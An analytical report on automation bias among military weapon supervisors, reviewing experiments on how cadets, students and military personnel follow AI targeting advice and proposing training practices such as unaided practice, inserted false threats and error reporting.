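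Giving orders may have a similar effect. In an earlier experiment with volunteers, *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) found a reduced sense of agency both in people who obeyed orders to give shocks and in those who issued them. A brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, again linked obeying orders to a weaker sense of agency, but it included only 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians (Neuroscience News, *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*). In a strike based on a target list, one person approves the target and others carry out the attack, so possibly none of them feels that the attack was their own act.

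None of these experiments involved a machine that gave advice, but two others at Belgium's Royal Military Academy did. In both, participants played drone operators who chose whether to attack, and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Participants | Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 31 cadets | Basic display | 84 |
| 31 cadets | Basic display and a risk rating | 72 |
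| 31 cadets | Basic display and a recommendation | 59 |
| 36 cadets and officers | No AI | 75 |
| 36 cadets and officers | AI recommendation | 69 |
| 36 cadets and officers | 15 seconds to decide | 73 |
| 36 cadets and officers | 4 seconds to decide | 71 |

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), the smaller experiment, was a pilot study in which an attack could kill allied soldiers. If a cadet held fire, the enemy killed five allies. If the cadet attacked near a group of 20 allies who each had a 30% chance of dying, the attack would kill six on average, so holding fire was better. Cadets felt less responsible when the machine helped them, but its help didn't significantly change how often they attacked or their sense of agency, measured by the gap between key press and tone.

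Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, added civilians and infrastructure to the scenarios. Participants attacked in 60% of the morally difficult cases. AI advice and the shorter deadline each slightly reduced how responsible participants felt, but the researchers reported no effect of either on how often they attacked.

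Someone who acts on a recommendation shares the decision with the people who built and approved the software, so feeling less responsible is not necessarily a moral failing. Cadets may also give the answer they think their academy wants. So far, these experiments support the claim that machine advice makes people feel less responsible, but not that it makes them more willing to kill.

### Interfaces as moral buffers

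The engineer Mary Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that any interface able to harm people, including one in a hospital, can become the kind of "moral buffer" that the ICRC warns about in weapons.

Part of her case is about distance. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told people to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70% refused when the victim was close by, but only 35% when the victim was out of sight and contact. She also cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who found that soldiers often refused to fire in hand-to-hand combat but almost never refused at long range.

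However, physical distance doesn't determine how much an overseer sees of a target. The overseer of an armed drone may be thousands of kilometres away and still watch a man with his family for hours, while a target-list reviewer may work much closer to the fighting and see only a file. If Cummings is right, the buffer should be stronger for the reviewer.

Delegating to a machine can also make people behave worse in civilian life. Scientific American describes experiments in which thousands of people cheated more when they gave a task to AI, especially if they could avoid explicitly telling it to cheat. A commander who lowers the threshold on a targeting program is in a similar position, since he never has to name the extra people who will die. But killing is far more serious than cheating in an experiment, and people may resist it much more strongly.

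Accountability may counteract the buffer. Cummings describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people in a flight simulation who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds of automation bias than people who did not. This finding is more likely than most to carry over, because it depends on how an organisation treats its staff, which an army can copy. The effect would depend on who asks for the explanation. A reviewer who must justify every rejection to a commander short of targets will probably approve more targets.

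### Relief from killing

If automation makes killing feel less personal, it may also spare soldiers some moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. *A Taste of Armageddon*, another article in the Journal of Military Ethics, examines whether armed forces therefore have a duty to let machines do the killing. It treats moral injury and moral deskilling as two ways a person's character can deteriorate, and finds that reducing moral injury creates difficult trade-offs for military virtue.

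The case for relief should be taken seriously, because an army that sends people to kill owes them some protection from the consequences. But that case applies best to weapons that choose their own targets. Drone crews still choose whom to attack and often see the result on video, so we could not use even reliable figures on moral injury among them to judge how people fare when a machine makes the choice. A reviewer who felt little when approving a strike may also feel a great deal two years later, on learning that the file was out of date and that children lived in the house.

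Guilt can also be useful. A supervisor who dreads killing the wrong person has a strong reason to check again, and a buffer that spares him that dread may also remove his reason to check. If an army automates part of the work and finds its supervisors less distressed, it should also check whether they question as many doubtful targets as before.

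## Check the prediction against experiments on target identification

Civilian research on automation bias predicts that weapon supervisors will often follow a machine's wrong advice. Several teams have tested this with military tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, army cadets followed wrong advice in about 4% of rounds. In another, students changed more than half of the answers that a robot disputed.

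### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some features partly or fully hidden.

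In most rounds, participants then got advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected this to depend on people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their model, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people in the middle of the range and fell to 16% for those with the most background. They explain that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate it, and experts know its limits.

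There is little evidence about experts. Judging by the published coefficients, the 16% is the curve's value for someone with a perfect background score of 1. Nobody scored above 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%. The researchers also compared different people and did not teach anyone about AI, so the curve can't show that a short AI course would make supervisors more gullible.

People who got all five practice rounds right also changed their answers less often after AI advice, 18% of the time compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The average participant got 2.65 practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so much of this reliance may have been sensible.

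### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, recruited from a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could work out the answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
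|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including rounds where the advice was correct and nobody could make this error. The adjusted figures cover only rounds with wrong advice, which is the main reason they are about twice as high. They also control for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, don't overlap.

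Kahn and colleagues count every unchanged answer after correct advice as algorithm aversion, and report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often. But this measure seems to include people who were already right. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers (77% correct), they were already right in about 199 of the roughly 258 rounds with correct advice. That leaves about 59 rounds in which the advice could have corrected them, and they refused it in about 30, or half. This estimate is rough, because if 85% of their first answers were right, they refused only about a quarter of the useful corrections.

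The cadets also changed their answer more often when the researchers described the adviser as "extensively" tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in training (4.6%). The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. A supervisor who trusts a claim of extensive testing is well calibrated only if the claim is true.

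### Did training protect the cadets?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) claims more than the experiment supports. Kahn and colleagues did not train anyone or compare cadets with different amounts of training. They suggest that a West Point education may explain the result, but say they can't prove it.

The cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, and 59% had a scientific or technical education, against 36%. The statistical adjustment for practice scores helps, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also came from nine countries. They all answered in 2022 and the cadets all answered three years later, so no adjustment can separate the effect of that gap from the effect of attending West Point.

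Knowing more about AI doesn't clearly explain the difference either. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a revised version of the background index. Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, so on that curve people like the cadets would rely on AI the most. Horowitz and Kahn's raw averages peak much lower, which fits better with Kahn and colleagues' view that the cadets were already past the peak. But within the West Point comparison, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

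The experiment also tested only commission errors. Cadets could change their answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment didn't measure how often they would miss an enemy aircraft because the software gave no warning. The stakes were tiny, since cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for taking part, however well they did.

### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a more emotional task. Participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a strike can do, and then imagined that they controlled an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember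 which symbol it had carried.

A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot did not process the pictures. It disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right, and participants never learned which answers were correct.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults |
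| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The drop in accuracy applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed with the person. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy across all rounds of the laboratory experiment fell only to about 63%. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a university press release, reports a fall from about 70% to about 50% without mentioning that this covers only the rounds with disagreement.

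Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, because the advice was worthless. But the participants had some reason to defer. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100, and online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been better at the task, following it would have been reasonable.

The participants' mistake was to believe in the robot's ability with almost no evidence. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but in the laboratory it had also agreed with every participant in the practice round. A weapon supervisor who never learns the outcome of a strike could hold a similarly unsupported belief in a system's ability for years.

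More encouragingly, people were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they resist bad advice more when the advice is to kill.

### Putting the results on one scale

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers counted differently. The cadets' 3.9% is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, while the students' 58.3% is a share of only the rounds in which the robot's answer differed from theirs, and it includes wrong answers that the students corrected.

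The published figures allow a fairer comparison. In 100 rounds with disagreement, about 72 of the students' first answers were right. The students reversed 58 answers and ended with 54 right. They must therefore have corrected about 20 wrong answers and abandoned about 38 of the 72 right ones, or 53%.

| Right answer abandoned or wrong advice followed, as a share of | Cadets | Matched civilians | Students with the robot |
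|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds with AI advice | 4% | 9% | 19% |
| Rounds with wrong advice | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer | 10% | 35% | 53% |

The last row is the best measure of how well people resist wrong advice from a machine. The figures for the cadets and civilians are based on the assumptions that half the advice was wrong and that their first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds. If the civilians' first answers improved to 65% accuracy in the real rounds, their figure would fall from 35% to 28%. For the students, the assumption is that their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed.

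On this scale the students were still about five times as likely as the cadets to give up a right answer, but only one and a half to two times as likely as the matched civilians.

### What could explain the remaining gap

The most likely explanation is that the aircraft task gave people something to check. In the easier rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide. The students had only a fading memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and they learned nothing by looking at the photograph again.

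The philosophical article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. The aircraft task could produce either form, but the drone task offered no evidence to look up, so it mainly measured what people do when they are unsure and can't check.

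Confidence seems to matter for the same reason. Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, and those who changed it had rated theirs at 49. The cadets had just learned from practice that they were good at the task.

The robot's humanlike body explains little. In the laboratory, students reacted much the same to a life-sized robot in the room and to one on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed 68% of disputed answers when a humanlike robot disagreed, and 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. The robot's persistence can't explain much either. In most versions the robot spoke up again if someone refused its advice, but the text-box machine did not.

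Military training can't be the whole explanation, because the matched civilians had none and still seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the students did. The two tasks differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

An officer should therefore ask whether a supervisor can check the advice and how well they know their own accuracy. An air-defence crew member who can read an aircraft's altitude on a console is more like the cadets, while a reviewer who sees a name and a rating is more like the students, although Holbrook and colleagues did not design their task to resemble real targeting. Every case in both experiments had a right answer, but there is often none when a reviewer has to judge whether someone is a fighter.

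### Israeli military personnel and a copy of a targeting system

The largest experimental study with military personnel suggests that they trust machines too little. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a copy of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. This description comes from the abstract of their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

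Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

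The result is hard to reconcile with B.'s account of approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds each, but both may be accurate. Unlike B., the survey participants were under no pressure to approve targets, and they knew that researchers were studying them. In a country with conscription, "military personnel" can also include many people who have never approved a target.

Comparing two sources also can't show whether people trust either of them too much. Suppose the evidence justifies 50 of 100 proposed strikes, and officers approve 80 when a human analyst proposes them and 70 when software does. The officers trust the software less than the analyst, but they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes when the software proposes them.

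The effect of detailed information is ambiguous for the same reason. It may have helped people judge each strike on its merits, as the researchers believe, or it may have made the software's proposals more persuasive, including the bad ones. To find out which, researchers need to test whether the information helps people reject recommendations that are known to be wrong.

### What a short experiment leaves out

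The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study made 12 decisions. Nobody in these experiments used a system for months, so the results can't show whether people grow careless with it, learn its faults, or lose the ability to work without it.

The advice in both experiments was also right only about half the time, which is far worse than most armies would tolerate. Real tools can be much better. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on a US Air Force experiment in which at least one AI tool produced more plans than American, Canadian and British personnel, in less time and with fewer errors. That experiment compared machines with people, but an officer also needs to know how often people catch a good machine's rare mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when the automation was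 consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The two target-identification experiments may therefore underestimate how often supervisors would follow a wrong recommendation from a good system.

Supervisors in real jobs also face consequences for their decisions. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* argues that the legal and career risks of a wrong choice push commanders towards the software's answer. An anonymous survey removes that pressure, along with fear, fatigue and anger. According to a reader who discussed *Black Box Warfare* under Schneier's post, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, a peacetime survey could understate how many strikes the same people would approve in war.

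### The missing study

None of these experiments followed serving operators before, during and after months of work with a targeting system. An army about to introduce such a system could run that study at little extra cost, because it rarely equips every unit at once. It could randomly choose which units get the software first and use the units still waiting as a comparison group, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked.

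Researchers would test how well everyone performs without the software before it arrives, again after six months, and once more after taking it away for a few weeks. The tests would use recorded cases with known answers, such as radar tracks or drone footage that someone later checked on the ground. If units with the software scored lower at six months than units still waiting for it, that would be good evidence of deskilling. The last test would show how quickly the skill returns.

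Researchers would measure reliance in a separate set of tests, with the software on. In some cases the software would give a wrong recommendation, and in others it would miss a target and make no recommendation, so that researchers could count omission errors too. Only some cases would include evidence that the operator could open and check. Researchers would log what each operator opened to learn whether people who followed wrong advice had failed to look or had looked and deferred anyway. They would also give some operators the same advice under a human analyst's name, to test whether operators trust machines in particular or advice in general.

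The hardest choice is how many cases with wrong advice to include. Each group needs about 170 of them to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between the cadets (8%) and the civilians (18%). That means about 340 cases per group if half the advice is wrong, and about 8,600 if only 2% is wrong.

A hundred reviewers who each handle 20 proposals a day would get through 8,600 in less than five days. The study would need more cases if it assigned whole units to each group, since people in a unit tend to behave alike. Air-defence crews would need many more hours in a simulator, because realistic watches contain so few engagements.

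No ethical experiment can feed false targets to people conducting real strikes. Evans and colleagues could slip extra X-rays into radiologists' daily work because they could correct the record before any patient came to harm. An army could come close to that design with a long exercise in which operators work full shifts on what looks like their ordinary queue, at consoles not connected to a weapon.

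## Choose which training practices to borrow

Airlines, hospitals and airports use several practices to keep people capable when they work with machines. An officer may be able to borrow one even if nobody knows how much skill weapon supervisors lose, because a good exercise can help even a crew that has lost none. But each practice depends on conditions that a missile battery or a targeting office may lack.

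### Simulator checks and work without the machine

Airline pilots return to the simulator at least once a year, and an examiner can fail them. Since 2019, American rules have also required them to practise certain emergencies by hand, including the loss of reliable airspeed readings. That fault set off the stall warning for 15 of the 16 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested several years earlier. The rule addresses a known weakness, but rehearsal may not prepare pilots for faults that nobody thought to include. In Casner's study, pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled them no better than the other pilots.

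Omer Ahmad of University College London has similarly proposed regular practice sessions without AI for doctors, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. The proposal is sensible but largely untested. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, found none that later tested doctors without the software.

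The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to doubt that regular unaided work is enough to preserve skill. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If they did lose skill or attention, this unaided work did not prevent it. One possible reason is that nobody told them which growths they had missed, so an army that adopts unaided practice should use cases with known answers.

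Air-defence crews can practise classifying radar tracks without automation. Kahn and colleagues' CSET report on automation bias describes a manual mode on both Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system. The operator decides whether each track is friendly, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, radio emissions and response to a friend-or-foe signal. Crews could do this regularly with recorded tracks. Hawley considers a whole ballistic-missile engagement too fast and complex for people to carry out by hand, so crews couldn't practise that unaided.

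A reviewer of target lists could practise unaided by searching old drone footage that someone later checked on the ground. The overseer of a loitering munition has few unaided tasks to practise, and would gain more from practice in deciding when to call off an attack.

### Inserting false threats

At many airports, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to a small share of screeners' bag scans. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the item was artificial. This method, called threat image projection, makes threats seem more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

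Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions, made over four years at a European airport, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software added a threat to 2.9% of images. The researchers compared several hundred screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, where they caught 79% of the real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle through security. Screeners with higher scores on the artificial threats did better in the covert tests, so the scores can identify people who need more training. But the scores overstate real performance, so a screener who finds 90% of the artificial threats will probably find a smaller share of real ones.

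The airport had no comparison group that worked without insertions, so its data can't show whether the insertions improved detection. Two sets of laboratory experiments tested this, with different results:

- Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding extra trials with known targets raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68% to 76%, with no significant rise in false alarms.
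- Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had students search for simulated tumours. Adding fake targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Compared with a system in which two people read each image, students found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. They became no better at telling tumours from harmless spots.

Chen and Howe suspect that fake targets help only when real ones are easy to distinguish from their surroundings. This matters for weapons because a false alarm at an airport means opening a bag, whereas one by a missile crew may kill an allied pilot, as happened in 2003. Inserting only fake enemy missiles could make crews too ready to fire. An army should also insert fake friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled, and give crews credit for holding fire.

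Crews can do this safely only on a console that can't launch anything. A reviewer's fake files likewise need a secure barrier between the exercise and the people who carry out strikes.

The airport data also show how many cases a fair test needs. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in performance, as opposed to chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 insertions gave a reliability of 0.7. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens if a test becomes k times as long:

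new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the original reliability. For an exam with ten cases, k is 0.1 and the predicted reliability is 0.07 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.19. If missile operators differ as much as screeners do, about four-fifths of the variation in their scores on such an exam would be due to chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and reaching that level took 214 insertions on average.

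### Reporting mistakes and near misses

American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so these reports give airlines more to learn from.

Reporting close calls could help an army too, but only if it acts on the reports. Hawley recalls several accounts of close calls during the 1991 Gulf War in which Patriot's automatic mode had trouble identifying aircraft. The Army still came out of the war more confident in that mode.

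CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) recommends that units appoint officers to document AI flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already do with other mishaps. These officers would need some independence, because a commander may not welcome a report that blames a rushed review. The extra work of reporting also matters. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* supports reporting errors such as missed polyps but warns against burdening doctors heavily.

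People may raise concerns outside official channels if they think they are being ignored. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, the pilot's account of the ejection appeared on social media. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent another such incident.

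Error reporting suits air-defence crews better than target-list reviewers, who rarely learn that they were wrong. Reviewers could still report which recommendations they rejected and why. If several reviewers reject the same kind of case, the software may have a fault that none of them could prove alone.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's advice

A supervisor can also record a judgment before seeing the software's advice. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments, people who saw the advice only after inspecting the image coped better with a short deadline than people who got no advice.

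But deciding first doesn't ensure that people stand by their judgment. The students in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment also answered before the robot did, and they still gave up about half of the right answers it disagreed with. Since no group saw the robot's advice first, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

The practice also reveals where the person and the machine disagree. Suppose a reviewer is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the software is right in 90, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 74 cases, of which two are wrong, and a second reviewer can concentrate on the other 26. But if the reviewer is also wrong in every case the software gets wrong, they will agree on 90 cases and be wrong in ten of them. The reviewer's first answers also give the army a continuous record of unaided performance, provided someone later establishes the correct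 answers.

Reviewers have time to do this, but hiding the software's rating isn't enough. If the software selected every file in the queue, a file's presence there is already a recommendation. An army could mix in files that the software did not select, but that would mean more work and more intrusion into the lives of people nobody suspects.

A missile crew can't form an independent judgment first when it learns of a threat from the software's alarm. In quiet hours, however, it could classify each passing aircraft before displaying the software's label.

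### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues use the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. Both systems can identify threats, recommend targets for a person to approve, or fire unless a person stops them, but the two services used these functions differently.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred control | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favoured decisions by people |
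| Identifying an aircraft | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system | Several qualified sailors took part, even when the system was in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Investigators criticised rote drills | A 1991 manual warned that friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty |

The comparison makes it plausible that training and staffing affect how much people trust a machine, but it doesn't prove that the Navy's approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues compare a few accidents, not accident rates, and the two services were working in different conditions. Patriot crews in 2003 were monitoring airspace full of friendly aircraft, while the USS Vincennes was in a sea fight in 1988. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned.

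Distrust of equipment also does not necessarily make a crew more careful about killing. The same manual told sailors that if time was short and an aircraft gave no correct friend-or-foe response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Tornado that Patriot shot down gave no correct response.

The Gettysburg shootdown is further evidence against a simple contrast between the services. The ship's friend-or-foe equipment and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks. Investigators found that people on board nevertheless wrongly believed both were working, an assumption the manual had warned against. The crew mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed the first aircraft after its crew ejected, and another passed within about two aircraft lengths of the second.

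The Gettysburg had spent almost 60% of its time at sea apart from the carrier whose aircraft it was supposed to protect. One official wanted a joint exercise longer than two days, so the crews could find out what did not work and try something else. The U.S. Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues did not firmly challenge a mistake.

Training was only part of the problem. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis afterwards. Ding's *Machine Failing* describes a similar pattern after the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

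### What Hawley wanted the Army to change

Hawley warns that a poorly trained crew makes a system automatic in practice. An army can check for this by looking at whether its crews ever reject a wrong recommendation.

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley distinguishes expertise from the ability to complete a drill. An expert operator can think critically about an unfamiliar situation. Developing that ability takes hard cases, experienced mentors and several years in the job, which is longer than the Army usually allows.

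Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, in which learners work on specific weaknesses with feedback from experts. The course used separate training equipment, new lessons and experienced soldiers as instructors. Hawley reports positive results with members of an operational Patriot unit, but gives no scores or comparison group. Units could later get the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important.

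After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications and included incidents like the shootdowns in training. It also added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents an engagement unless an operator explicitly agrees to it. This replaced the improvised practice of leaving launchers on standby. Crews needed more training to learn when and how to use the new control.

By 2017 Hawley was less optimistic about training. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, because people are poor at staying alert and intervening at the right moment. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. That may be too strong, since the Army added Weapon Safe to a system it had used for two decades. Still,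 training can't give a crew information that the display leaves out.

### How a crew can pass with the wrong cues

A simulator can present only the situations its designers have imagined. Suppose every friendly aircraft in a Patriot simulator sends the correct friend-or-foe signal and every enemy fails to. A crew that checked only that signal could score 100%, but it would mistake an allied aircraft with broken signalling equipment for an enemy, and nobody could tell this from the crew's certificate.

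Something similar can happen at airports. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with artificial threats. They judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and some were in places where no attacker would hide them. A screener could score well by looking for such flaws instead of for weapons.

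Scores rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have begun to recognise the stored images, because the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year.

Becker and colleagues found another limit, even when the inserted targets looked right. Students searched for two letters, and when only one appeared in the extra trials, they got no better at detecting the other. In a later experiment, students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had inserted most often. A crew that practises mainly against one type of missile may therefore be little better prepared for a new kind of drone.

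Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep running covert tests alongside artificial images, because tests with real items show whether the training works outside the software. An army could run a similar test by disconnecting a battery's launchers and then flying one of its own aircraft towards the battery with the aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment switched off. The simulator's designers should not plan these tests, because the tests could then repeat the simulator's mistakes about the enemy.

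### Practising refusal

Simulator checks, unaided identification and false threats mainly train technical skill. They test whether a supervisor can identify an object and operate the system. Supervisors don't practice restraint when a test rewards every correct detection.

After the first report that the Gettysburg had fired, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A crew can repeatedly practise stopping an attack so that it knows who gives the order and which control to use. Drills should often end without a launch, so that holding fire doesn't feel like a failure to complete the exercise.

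Deciding first could also give supervisors practice in moral judgment, if they have to answer separately whether the target is what the software says it is and whether the attack should go ahead. A trainer might present a confirmed fighter with a child beside him and ask supervisors to explain their decision. Colleagues could challenge the answer, even though nobody can mark it right or wrong. Incident reporting could also help, if the army protects people who report that they refused a recommendation.

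There is no good evidence yet that exercises like these make people more willing to refuse in war. Vallor's doubt that the moral stakes in simulators are high enough applies to all of these exercises. The exercises would at least give supervisors practice in saying no to a superior, which no detection test does.

### What international texts ask of states

In 2023 the United States launched a legally non-binding Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which other governments can endorse. It asks states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its abilities and limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

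The same year, a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on a report that mentions appropriate training and instructions for operators. The group's later working drafts also mention measures against automation bias.

These texts give officers a reason to ask for training time and money, but don't specify which exercises to use or how to test whether the exercises work. A government could claim to have met the Declaration's request with a lecture on automation bias, even if its crews never practised rejecting a wrong recommendation.
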